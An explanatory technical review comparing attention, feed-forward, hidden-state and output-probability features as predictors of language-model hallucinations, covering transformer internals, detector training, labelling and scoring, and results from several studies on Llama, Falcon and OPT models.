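# Attention, feed-forward and output-probability features compared as predictors of whether a language model's answer is correct

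## Which features are compared, and how is a winner decided?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its wrong answers, which researchers usually call hallucinations, tend to read as smoothly as its right ones. One way to catch them is to record numbers from the model's computation while it answers, then train a small classifier to predict from those numbers whether the answer is wrong. The classifier is called a detector, and the numbers are called its features.

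Attention blocks carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward blocks process each token separately. A running vector, the hidden state, accumulates the output of both, and the last step turns it into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers have trained detectors on all of these features and disagree about which predicts errors best. The choice also affects which models a detector can be used on. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *InternalInspector I²*, trained detectors on internal vectors, and they concede that their method cannot run on proprietary models whose owners keep those vectors private. A detector that uses only output probabilities needs much less access.

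### One token through one layer

Most current language models are transformers, which means a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Take the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and follow its last token, "is", through Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023 and that many of these studies use. The model starts by looking up a vector of 4,096 numbers for the token. This is the token's first hidden state, and each layer changes it by addition:

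h = h_prev + a + m

Here h_prev is the hidden state that enters the layer, a is the attention output, m is the feed-forward output, and h is the hidden state that leaves. Each is a vector of 4,096 numbers. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller form of the equation that shows the order of the steps. The attention block receives a rescaled copy of h_prev and produces a. The feed-forward block then receives a rescaled copy of h_prev + a and produces m. The feed-forward output therefore depends on the attention output, so the two features being compared are not fully independent.

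The hidden state overlaps with both even more. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and point out that it is the sum of the starting vector and every block's output so far. After layer 20, it is a sum of 41 vectors.

Inside the attention block, 32 heads work in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to "is" and to every earlier token, and the weights add up to one. As Elhage and colleagues describe it, the head computes a value vector from each token's hidden state, takes the weighted average of these vectors, and multiplies it by a matrix to get the head output. The 32 head outputs add up to the attention output.

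The feed-forward block processes each token separately. In Llama-2-7B, two matrices each widen the token's vector from 4,096 numbers to 11,008, and a third brings it back to 4,096, according to the module list in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Savine, 2025). The 11,008 numbers in the middle are the feed-forward neurons, and the final 4,096 are the feed-forward output.

After the last of 32 layers, the output matrix converts the hidden state into 32,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which gives the output probabilities. If the model has worked correctly, most of the probability is on "Berlin".

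| Feature | Where it arises | Size for one token in Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Inside the attention block | 1,024 heads in all, each with one weight per token so far |
| Head output | Inside the attention block | 128 numbers per head before the final matrix, 4,096 after it |
| Attention output | Leaving the attention block | 4,096 per layer |
| Feed-forward neurons | Inside the feed-forward block | 11,008 per layer |
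| Feed-forward output | Leaving the feed-forward block | 4,096 per layer |
| Hidden state | After each layer | 4,096 per layer |
| Output probabilities | After the last layer | 32,000, once |

Newer models of about this size have kept some of these numbers and changed others. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a later family of open models, lists a 7B model with the same 32 layers, 32 heads and 4,096-wide hidden state. The 8B model in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), which follows the design of Llama 3, also keeps the hidden-state width but has 14,336 feed-forward neurons per layer and a vocabulary of 128,256. *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024), a paper on memory use in training, notes that the feed-forward layer and the vocabulary are growing relative to the hidden state.

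Few detectors use raw values for every type of feature. The number of attention weights grows with the length of the text, so researchers condense them. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reduces each head's weights to one number, which is the average weight on the tokens of the supplied text divided by the sum of that average and the average weight on the tokens the model has written. This gives 1,024 features for a 7B model. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the entropy of each head's weights, which rises as the head spreads its attention over more tokens. For output probabilities, it uses the lowest token probability in the answer, the worst token rank, and the product of all the token probabilities.

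Several features in the table use the logit lens, which takes a vector from the middle of the network and passes it through the model's own final normalisation, output matrix and softmax, skipping the remaining layers. The result is a next-token distribution for that point in the network. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) uses it to follow a candidate answer's probability from layer to layer, along with the tuned lens, a refinement that first applies a correction trained for each layer. Yang and colleagues apply the logit lens separately to the attention output, the feed-forward output and the hidden state, and keep only the entropy of each distribution, so a 32-layer model yields 96 numbers. Entropy is −Σ p log p over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, it is 0 when one token has all the probability and about 10.4 when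 32,000 tokens share it equally. Yang and colleagues caution that a distribution from an attention or feed-forward output alone reflects only one contribution and should not be treated as a prediction by the model.

### One name, two features

Papers often use one name for features in two different rows of the table, and "attention" is the worst case. The lookback ratios of Chuang and colleagues come from attention weights, while the "attention states" of Beigi and colleagues are attention outputs. The weights show where a head took information from, but not what the information was. For example, a head might have identical weights for "The capital of Germany is" and "The capital of France is", with the same weight on the country's name in both. The attention outputs must still differ somewhere in the network, because information about the country can reach the last token only through attention.

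It is sometimes unclear from a paper's wording whether its attention feature is the attention weights or the attention output. In *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023) use "self-attention scores", which sounds like weights. But they train the same fixed-size network on these scores as on two other features, and use a recurrent network only for the one feature whose length varies with the question. This suggests that the scores are the attention output, but doesn't prove it.

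"Activation" is nearly as ambiguous. Beigi and colleagues use "activation states" to mean hidden states, while the "activation map" of Wang and colleagues consists of feed-forward neurons. Other papers define their units explicitly. For example, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a neuron as a unit in the wide middle layer of the feed-forward block, so a model's total is its number of layers times that width. Llama-2-7B has about 352,000 neurons by this definition, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has about 2.3 million.

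The terms "attention probe" and "MLP probe" usually describe the classifier, not the feature. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network of a few layers. It is the usual name for the feed-forward block and also for a common type of detector. The "MLP probe" in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) is a network with layers of 256 and 64 units that takes hidden states as input. The same study computes the entropy of attention weights as a separate signal, so a reader who goes by the names alone will misread its results. The "MLPProbe" in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's *PARALLAX* (2026) also runs on hidden states.

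An "attention probe" is a classifier that learns which tokens to rely on. In *ReLope* (2026), the probe learns a single query vector, scores each token's hidden state against it, converts the scores to weights, and classifies the weighted sum of the hidden states. It does not use the language model's own attention weights. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) uses the term the same way. Its finding that attention probing beats linear probing is therefore a comparison of two classifiers on the same hidden states.

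### Holding everything else equal

For a fair comparison, an experimenter runs one model on one set of questions, keeps its answers and their labels, and splits them once into training and test sets. The experimenter then trains the same classifier separately on each kind of feature, changing nothing else. Beigi and colleagues nearly do this. They record attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and hidden states at the last input token in all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B. Each kind forms a 32 by 4,096 grid, so the same convolutional network can learn from any of them.

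The features being compared often differ in size. Logistic regression, the simplest common detector, multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds a constant and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. It has 4,097 parameters to fit on one layer's hidden state and 1,025 on the lookback ratios. The larger input may hold more signal, but it also makes it easier for the detector to memorise its training answers. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem because they compared three entropies per layer with methods that use one number per layer. To test whether this mattered, they gave a detector three copies of the hidden state's entropy, which matched the length without adding information. The detector did about as well as with one copy, so length alone did not explain their result.

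The classifier can also differ between features. Snyder and colleagues use one random 80/20 split per dataset and the same network, with a hidden layer of 256 units, for output probabilities, self-attention and feed-forward activations. Their fourth feature, which measures how much each word of the question contributed to the answer, varies in length, so they use a recurrent network for it. A gap between this feature and the other three could therefore come from the feature or the classifier. Comparing a trained detector with a raw score, such as the average log-probability of an answer, raises a similar problem because only the detector has been trained.

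Researchers also have to choose which token and layer to take features from. Snyder and colleagues use the first generated token and, by default, the last layer. Chuang and colleagues average over a span of the answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu average hidden states over the whole response at four depths. Wang and colleagues list five options for the token choice: all tokens together, each token separately, the first token, the last token, or a sliding window. These choices can change how features rank, so comparing features taken from different positions does not isolate the effect of feature type.

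The answers may come from a source other than the model whose internal states are recorded. A transformer's internal states at a given token depend only on the text up to that token, so an experimenter can feed in a prompt with a finished answer and record the states as if the model were writing it. This is called forced decoding. It recovers the original states when the model wrote the answer itself, but it works for any text. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, had Llama-2-13B write responses and then recorded states for the same responses from the 7B and 70B versions. A detector trained on those states predicts errors in text that the recorded model never wrote. Another risk with ready-made answers is that the wrong ones may simply have a different style. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that four of the six datasets they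 examined put both a correct and a false answer into the prompt. On one of these, a comparison of the wording, with no access to the model, separated the two almost perfectly.

### What counts as a wrong answer

A detector learns whatever its labels encode, and there are three common ways to get them. The easiest is string matching. Snyder and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer, ignoring capitalization, so both "Berlin" and "Berlin, which is also its most populous city" pass. They checked a sample by hand and found high agreement with human judgement. Jiang and colleagues look for the answer within the first ten tokens and filter out responses with negations, since "not Berlin" contains "Berlin" too. String matching also marks a correct answer as wrong when it paraphrases the reference answer.

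People have to label longer texts. CH-Wang and colleagues had three people mark, in each response, the smallest stretches of text that would need changing, and counted a token as hallucinated if at least two of them marked it. The three agreed only moderately on whether a response contained any hallucination. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.39 to 0.55 over the three tasks. Labels this noisy limit how well any detector can perform, whatever features it uses.

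The third option is to have another language model judge the answers. Chuang and colleagues used GPT-4o, whose labels agreed with human labels 97% of the time on a set of 70 summaries. That is reassuring for summaries of news articles, but 70 is a small sample.

The meaning of a label also depends on the task. In a closed-book question, such as "What is the capital of Germany?" with nothing else in the prompt, the model relies on what it learned in training, and the label records whether the answer is true. In a grounded task, such as summarising an article, the label records whether the answer follows from text in the prompt. Many papers call the first property factuality and the second faithfulness.

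A statement can be true and still be unsupported by the source text. In an example from CH-Wang and colleagues, a man in a story buys his wife a Nubian goat. A summary that calls the Nubian goat a British domestic breed is correct, but it counts as a hallucination because that fact is not in the story. They also altered the source on purpose in some test cases. One altered text ranks Elvis Presley among the least well-known musicians of the twentieth century, so the response that he was one of the most famous is labelled a hallucination. A detector that had learned to recognise true statements would fail on these cases. A common view is that feed-forward blocks store facts while attention retrieves material from the prompt. Different components could therefore plausibly matter for detecting false statements and for detecting unsupported ones, so a ranking of features on one task may not carry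 over to the other.

### Scoring the detectors

A detector gives each answer a risk score, and a threshold on that score determines whether the answer is classified as correct or incorrect. Beigi and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5. Accuracy is the share of answers the detector classifies correctly, and it means little without the base rate. In the question-answering data of Chuang and colleagues, 67.8% of the model's answers were correct, so a detector that labels every answer correct would be 67.8% accurate without catching any errors.

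F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. F1 also depends on the base rate. In the dialogue task of CH-Wang and colleagues, 70% of responses contained a hallucination, so flagging every response gives a precision of 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82. On their news summaries, where the rate was 28%, flagging every response gives an F1 of only 0.44, so a score of 0.75 is good there but poor on the dialogues.

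Most comparisons report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Suppose a detector scores two wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than all three right answers' scores, and the 0.4 is higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs of one wrong and one right answer are therefore in the correct order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

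That calculation used no threshold. With a threshold of 0.45, the same detector flags the answers scored 0.9 and 0.5, for an accuracy of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 also flags the answer scored 0.4, which raises both figures to 0.8. The AUROC is 0.83 at both thresholds. Halving every score wouldn't change it either, so a detector can have a high AUROC even if its scores are useless as probabilities.

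A detector may have a higher AUROC on one test set by chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu resampled their data to estimate how much the scores vary by chance, and the 95% intervals extended an average of 0.024 to either side, so a lead of 0.01 could easily be luck. When two detectors have scored the same answers, a paired test can detect smaller differences. CH-Wang and colleagues randomly swap the two detectors' outputs on individual answers and calculate how often this produces a gap as large as the real one.

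## What did an early four-way comparison on factual questions find?

Snyder and colleagues ran one of the earlier comparisons of this kind, first released in 2023 and published in 2024 at KDD, a data-mining conference. Their paper opens with two completions by Falcon-7B, a small open model. The model correctly gives Berlin as the capital of Germany, then writes that Tsar Peter I was born in 1984 and graduated in art history from a Croatian university. Both completions are fluent, so Snyder and colleagues looked for signs of the error inside the model, after it had read the question but before it wrote anything.

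The comparison used three families of open models in two sizes each: OpenLLaMA (7B and 13B), OPT (6.7B and 30B) and Falcon (7B and 40B). All six are far behind current models. The closed-book questions included 10,000 general trivia questions from TriviaQA. The rest were built from T-REx, a collection of facts stored as triples such as (France, Paris, capital of), and covered capitals (10,000 questions), founders (7,379) and birthplaces (10,000). Each model wrote its most likely answer, up to 100 tokens long. The strongest model, Falcon-40B, got 67% of the trivia questions right but only 6% of the birthplace questions.

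String matching is lenient with answers of this length, since a rambling answer can mention the right name by accident. Of the 100 labels checked by hand, 98 were correct, so labelling errors probably explain little of the results that follow.

The comparison covered four features: output probabilities, "self-attention scores", "fully-connected activations" (a feed-forward feature) and word-contribution scores computed with a method called Integrated Gradients.

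### What the "self-attention scores" probably are

The attention feature does not seem to be an attention weight between two tokens, although their notation gives it a superscript that pairs the last token of the question with the first token of the answer. The feed-forward feature has the same superscript, and a feed-forward block processes each token separately. They also record both features before the model generates the first answer token, when no attention weight between the two tokens can exist yet.

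The released code also suggests this reading. According to the README of Amazon Science's *Identifying Hallucinations in LLMs*, the program collects both internal features with forward hooks, which are functions that copy the output of a chosen part of the network. The README does not name the parts, but a hook on an attention block normally copies the attention output, so the attention feature is probably that output. Likewise, the feed-forward feature is probably the feed-forward output, not the wider layer of neurons.

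### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs. Here the output F is the probability of the token the model chose, and the inputs x are the numbers that represent the question's tokens. The method starts from a baseline b, which was all zeros in this study, and moves in a straight line to the real input. Along the way it measures how steeply F responds to each input:

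attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line from b to x

Without averaging, the attributions can add up to the wrong total. Suppose F is x₁ × x₂ and the input is (2, 3), so F is 6. The gradients at that point are 3 and 2. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 6 and 6, which add up to 12, twice the output. Along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the gradients average 1.5 and 1, so the attributions are 3 and 3, which add up to 6. Snyder and colleagues approximated the average with 50 steps.

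Each token's representation is a long vector, so its attributions are too. The researchers reduced each token's attributions to one number, the vector's length, which discards the signs. A word that lowered the probability of the chosen token therefore looks the same as one that raised it.

Attributions for wrong answers were slightly more spread out than those for correct answers on TriviaQA, but on average more concentrated on the T-REx questions. The researchers had expected a model to rely on a few important words when it can recall the answer and to draw on the whole question when it is guessing. One pair of Falcon-40B's answers fits this well. Most of the attribution was on "town" and "Mediterranean" when the model correctly placed the resort town of Sliema on Malta, but it was spread over the question when the model named the wrong Scottish hero as guardian of Scotland in 1297.

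The detectors trained on these attributions mostly failed, with an average AUROC of 0.51 over the larger models and 0.46 over the smaller ones. Some scores were well below 0.5, such as 0.34 for OPT-6.7B on capitals. With about 2,000 test questions, chance would almost never produce a score that low, and reversing the detector's ranking would give 0.66. This suggests a problem in training or scoring, though Snyder and colleagues describe the T-REx results as no better than random. The study is therefore weak evidence that attributions carry no information about errors.

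### How the other three features ranked

Each cell below gives the AUROC for output probabilities, attention and feed-forward, in that order.

| Model | TriviaQA | Capitals | Founders | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 0.68 / 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.66 / 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.59 / 0.77 / 0.71 |
| OpenLLaMA-13B | 0.72 / 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.62 / 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.81 / 0.80 |
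| OPT-6.7B | 0.66 / 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.66 / 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.65 / 0.65 / 0.72 |
| OPT-30B | 0.63 / 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.70 / 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.61 / 0.78 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.65 / 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.68 / 0.69 / 0.74 | 0.73 / 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.65 / 0.72 / 0.79 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.61 / 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.66 / 0.82 / 0.77 |

Snyder and colleagues give no averages, but these can be calculated from their unrounded scores. For the larger model in each family, the mean of 12 scores is 0.66 for output probabilities, 0.72 for attention and 0.73 for feed-forward. For the smaller models, the means are 0.66, 0.70 and 0.73.

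The internal features clearly predicted correctness better than output probabilities. The feed-forward detector beat the output-probability detector in 23 of 24 cases, and the attention detector beat it in 20. Output probabilities came first only for Falcon-7B on questions about founders.

Feed-forward and attention features are much closer to each other. Feed-forward scores higher in 15 of 24 cases, but nine of those are on the smaller models, and the two split the larger models' cases six to six. Feed-forward has a small average lead on the larger models, but without OPT-30B's birthplace questions, where it scored 0.78 and attention 0.61, attention would be very slightly ahead. Many of the other gaps are 0.02 or less, which is within the sampling error expected from a single test set.

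Feed-forward looks more consistent when one detector learns from all four datasets at once. It then beats attention on all six models, with a best score of 0.82 on Falcon-40B. But pooling lets a detector do well just by recognising which dataset a question came from, because Falcon-40B gets most trivia right and almost every birthplace wrong. If the pool kept the datasets at full size, recognising the dataset would be enough for an AUROC of about 0.77. The attention detector scored 0.79 on the pool, and the output-probability detector only 0.62.

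When the detectors had to give a yes or no, they barely improved on a constant guess. On TriviaQA, always predicting that Falcon-40B is right would be 67% accurate, while the detectors trained on output probabilities, feed-forward features and attention features reached 68%, 69% and 70%. On birthplaces, always predicting that the model is wrong would be 94% accurate, and the best detector only equalled that. An AUROC of 0.7 or 0.8 can still be useful for sorting answers by risk.

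Model size had no consistent effect on detection. Excluding Integrated Gradients, detection was better on the larger model in 18 of 36 comparisons across the three model families. For OpenLLaMA, it was better on the 13B model than on the 7B model in seven of 12 comparisons, and the feed-forward detector did worse on the 13B model on three of the four datasets. These scores don't support Snyder and colleagues' statement that detection was consistently better on the larger OpenLLaMA. On every dataset, the attention detector did better on the larger Falcon and worse on the larger OPT.

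They also trained a detector on all four features together for the larger models. Its average AUROC is 0.63, below that of output probabilities alone, and it beats the best single feature in only one of 12 cases. In principle, a detector can ignore features it does not need, so this result points to a training failure and is little evidence about whether the features overlap. Snyder and colleagues also suggest that training was the problem, because the combined input was much longer and the detector mixed a recurrent network with an ordinary one, which may need special handling. Later work has had somewhat more success combining features.

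### The newline

The models' first generated token was nearly always a line break. Snyder and colleagues put the share at 96% in their results and at 99.5% in their discussion, where Falcon's birthplace answers are an exception at 82%. The detectors therefore can't have relied mainly on which token came first. Even when the first token is the same line break, the internal vectors differ between answers that will turn out right and those that will turn out wrong.

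The line break also makes the comparison less fair to output probabilities. At that position, the distribution mostly reflects the prediction of a line break, and the probabilities for "Berlin" or "Malta" come a token later, while an internal vector can already hold information about the coming answer. Snyder and colleagues partly addressed this in preliminary runs by averaging the probabilities over all generated tokens, but this didn't meaningfully improve the results. On TriviaQA with Falcon-40B, the entropy gap between right and wrong answers also stayed about the same from token to token.

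Later evidence suggests that the form of the answer does matter. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, prompted LLaMA-3-8B to answer in one word so that its first-token probabilities would carry more information about the answer. This raised the AUROC of those probabilities from 0.65 to 0.72 on Mintaka, a set of factual questions, but the AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.69 on ParaRel, a set of questions about relations between entities.

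The choice of layer might not carry over either. Snyder and colleagues used the last layer because, in their results for Falcon-40B on TriviaQA, detectors on early layers did little better than chance and both internal features improved towards the end of the network. Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Shaking to Reveal*, got their best results from the middle layers of LLaMA-3-8B. Their detector, however, reads the question and answer together and measures how much the hidden state shifts when extra text follows.

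### Later tests

The closest follow-up is *Towards Improving Open-box Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models (LLMs)* by Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2024). They used three sets of closed-book questions to test LLaMA-7B and Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned to follow instructions. At the last token of the answer, averaged over layers, detectors using the feed-forward output scored within 0.01 of those using the hidden state. Detectors using attention heads scored 0.06 to 0.08 lower than the feed-forward ones in every test.

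The detectors had unequal inputs. Each attention detector received the output of a single head, which is 128 numbers in a model of this design, while each feed-forward detector received 4,096. So although the feed-forward advantage looks much clearer here than in the earlier study, a whole attention block might still match a whole feed-forward block.

Suresh and colleagues also tested how much worse a detector does when it uses hidden states from the end of the prompt instead of the end of the answer. For LLaMA-7B on TriviaQA, the score fell only from 0.78 to 0.77, but for Alpaca-7B it fell from 0.85 to 0.60. The six models in the 2023 comparison are plain text-completion models like LLaMA-7B, so its first-token results may not hold for models tuned as assistants.

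Luo and colleagues reran the early-detection method as a baseline on two newer assistant models, training it on only 100 labelled answers. On TriviaQA, it scored 0.68 with LLaMA-3-8B and 0.73 with Qwen2.5-7B. Perplexity, an untrained score based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, did better with LLaMA (0.77) but much worse with Qwen (0.53). Luo and colleagues report only one early-detection score per dataset, so their results don't show whether attention or feed-forward features predict better. *FACTCHECKMATE*, by Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, supports the broader claim that errors are predictable in advance, using a detector that reads hidden states before the model starts its answer.

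A detector that works this early may rely more on the question than on the model's knowledge, since some subjects and types of question are harder and a detector can learn which. Seo and colleagues tested this with a sentence encoder of only 22.7 million parameters that was given the questions but nothing from LLaMA-3-8B. A classifier trained on the encoder's output predicted LLaMA-3-8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83, depending on the dataset.

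The 2023 study has no such baseline. Asking only about capitals removes some of these shortcuts, because every question has the same form. But T-REx lists nearly 13,000 capital relationships, far more than there are countries, and the place name alone may indicate whether a question is obscure. This could inflate the advantage of internal features over output probabilities, since an internal vector contains more information about the question.

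Using the same subjects in training and test can make a large difference to a detector's score. On ParaRel, when the subjects were the same, Seo and colleagues' hidden-state detector scored 0.89 and the one-word output probabilities scored 0.69. On subjects absent from training, the hidden-state detector fell to 0.70, while the output probabilities scored 0.73.

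## Do feed-forward or attention outputs predict errors better?

On factual questions, all of them closed-book, feed-forward features have predicted errors about as well as attention features, or somewhat better. A popular theory of how transformers work implies that feed-forward outputs should predict errors best on closed-book questions and attention outputs should predict them best on grounded tasks. A 2024 study of Llama-2-7B found this pattern. However, a study of Llama-2-13B found a small feed-forward advantage on grounded tasks, and tests on newer models have favored feed-forward outputs in some cases and attention outputs in others.

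### The stored-facts hypothesis

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues showed that a feed-forward block has almost the same form as a key-value memory, which compares its input with a list of keys and returns a mixture of the matching values. The feed-forward output is a weighted sum:

m = k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + … + kₙvₙ

Each v is a value, a vector learned in training that stays the same for every input. Each k is a number that depends on how strongly the input matches the corresponding key. These numbers are the feed-forward neurons, so one layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 memories. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key responds to a pattern in the text and its value represents the tokens likely to come next. For example, after "The capital of Germany is", a neuron that responds to mentions of Germany's capital could add a vector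 that makes "Berlin" more probable.

The view that feed-forward blocks recall facts is still common. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the feed-forward block, and CH-Wang and colleagues cite evidence that researchers can edit a model's facts by changing feed-forward weights. If feed-forward blocks recall facts and attention retrieves information from the prompt, a failed recall should be clearest in the feed-forward output, and a misreading of an article in the prompt should be clearest in the attention output.

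The hypothesis could be right about where facts are stored but wrong about which output gives the best detector, because each block receives information from the other. Attention copies from hidden states that already contain the feed-forward outputs of earlier layers, so a fact that the model recalls at "Germany" in layer 10 can reach "is" through attention in layer 20. The feed-forward block also receives the attention output of its own layer.

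### A study that fits the hypothesis

Beigi and colleagues stacked the attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and hidden states from the end of the prompt in Llama-2-7B into a 32 × 4,096 × 3 array, which their detector treats as an image with three colour channels. ResNet18, a convolutional network designed for image recognition, condenses the array into a shorter vector, and a three-layer classifier converts that vector into a confidence score.

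Training minimises the sum of two losses. One is the usual classification loss, which penalises wrong verdicts, especially confident ones. The other is a contrastive loss:

loss = −log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ) ]

Here z⁺ comes from another answer with the same label, each z⁻ comes from an answer with the opposite label, and τ is a constant. The loss falls as z becomes more similar to z⁺ and less similar to the z⁻ vectors. Over many examples, this moves right answers closer to each other and away from wrong ones.

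To compare the features, Beigi and colleagues retrained the detector on each kind alone and in combinations. The table gives its accuracy.

| Dataset | Feed-forward | Attention | Hidden state | Feed-forward + attention | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 0.703 | 0.504 | 0.627 | 0.711 | 0.751 |
| MMLU (facts) | 0.717 | 0.535 | 0.641 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 0.634 | 0.602 | 0.617 | 0.692 | 0.763 |
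| BoolQA (common sense) | 0.693 | 0.592 | 0.650 | 0.684 | 0.812 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.615 | 0.728 | 0.624 | 0.771 | 0.807 |
| OpenBookQA (reading) | 0.577 | 0.707 | 0.635 | 0.719 | 0.791 |

Feed-forward outputs score almost 0.2 higher than attention outputs on both sets of factual questions. They also score higher on the commonsense questions, but by less. Attention outputs score more than 0.1 higher on both reading tasks. Hidden states score between the two on all six datasets.

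Detectors that combine features follow the same pattern, so a single lucky training run could not have produced it. On factual questions, every detector with feed-forward outputs scored at least 0.70, and the others scored at most 0.67. On the reading tasks, every detector with attention outputs scored at least 0.70, and the others scored at most 0.64.

A consistent pattern can still come from the detector, and the hidden-state results suggest that this detector doesn't make full use of its inputs. Hidden states are sums of these outputs and a starting vector, so a detector that has both outputs from every layer already has nearly all the information in the hidden states. Yet adding the hidden states raised accuracy on every dataset, by 0.04 to 0.13. Most of that gain must come from presenting the same information in a form the detector can use more easily. Some of the gap between feed-forward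 and attention outputs could have the same cause.

The training method matters about as much as the choice of feature. Removing the contrastive loss lowered the full detector's accuracy by 0.12 to 0.19, similar to the largest gaps between feed-forward and attention outputs. Beigi and colleagues did not repeat the feature comparison without this loss.

The attention result on TriviaQA is also suspiciously poor. Always predicting the more common label gives an accuracy of at least 0.5, so a detector at 0.504 has learned almost nothing. Snyder and colleagues also recorded their features at the end of the prompt, and their attention detectors reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.72 on TriviaQA with six other models from the same period. Accuracy and AUROC are not directly comparable, but attention outputs can evidently contain a useful signal on these questions. Beigi and colleagues don't report what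 share of Llama-2-7B's answers were correct, so the other scores are hard to compare with the accuracy of always predicting the more common label.

The grouping of the datasets may also be wrong. BoolQA normally comes with a passage for each yes-or-no question. If the prompts included these passages, BoolQA was a grounded task, and feed-forward outputs scored 0.10 higher than attention outputs on it.

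Beigi and colleagues also tested the full detector on datasets it was not trained on. It scored 0.76 to 0.84 when training and test questions came from the same dataset, and 0.67 to 0.74 when they came from two datasets in the same category. It scored 0.54 to 0.62 when it was trained only on other categories. They take this as a sign that different kinds of task have distinct internal patterns. That would fit the stored-facts hypothesis, but a detector that had learned quirks of its training datasets would show the same drop.

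### A feed-forward advantage on grounded tasks

CH-Wang and colleagues used only grounded tasks. Llama-2-13B wrote 4,684 summaries of news articles, 924 dialogue replies from a supplied sentence, and 4,998 restaurant descriptions from a list of attributes. The researchers trained a separate detector on each of the model's 80 blocks, two in each of its 40 layers.

The simplest detector is a logistic regression that uses one token's vector to predict whether the token is in text that annotators marked as unsupported. For a whole response, the detector classifies a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, learning the weights as an attention probe does. An ensemble uses another logistic regression to combine the predictions of all 80 detectors.

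CH-Wang and colleagues found that an ensemble of feed-forward detectors did slightly better than an ensemble of attention detectors, and the difference was statistically significant. The best single feed-forward detector also beat the best single attention detector and was a few layers deeper in the network. The stored-facts hypothesis predicts the opposite for all three tasks.

It is not entirely clear what the feed-forward detectors received. The attention detectors received the attention output, but what the paper calls the "feed-forward state" could be either the feed-forward output or the hidden state after the block has added that output. The hidden state would also include the attention output, so a small advantage for the feed-forward detectors would be unsurprising.

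Choosing between feed-forward and attention outputs mattered much less than using internal features at all. The table gives F1 for whole responses. The random baseline flags responses at a rate CH-Wang and colleagues tuned to maximize F1.

| Task | Random flagging | Log-probability | Best single block | Ensemble of 80 | Expert annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
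| Dialogue replies | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The average log-probability of the response was useful only for the summaries, and barely improved on random flagging on the other two tasks. The ensemble scored higher than a professional annotator on every task, but only 0.01 or 0.02 higher than the best single block. The blocks therefore seem to contain much the same information about these errors.

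Model size made no significant difference. Detectors did about equally well whether they were trained on the states of Llama-2 7B or 70B as it read the 13B model's responses. A small model's states therefore contain enough information to detect errors in a text it is reading, but this result doesn't show whether large and small models are equally easy to monitor while they write their own answers. The paper also doesn't report whether the feed-forward advantage held at all three sizes.

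The detectors often failed on new tasks. With equal amounts of training data, a detector trained on restaurant descriptions had an F1 of 0.86 on other restaurant descriptions. On the same test, one trained on dialogue replies scored 0.71, no better than random flagging, and one trained on summaries scored 0.06. Since more than half of the responses in this task contain errors, a score of 0.06 means that the detector flagged almost nothing. It might still have ranked the responses usefully but had a badly placed threshold, since F1 doesn't measure ranking.

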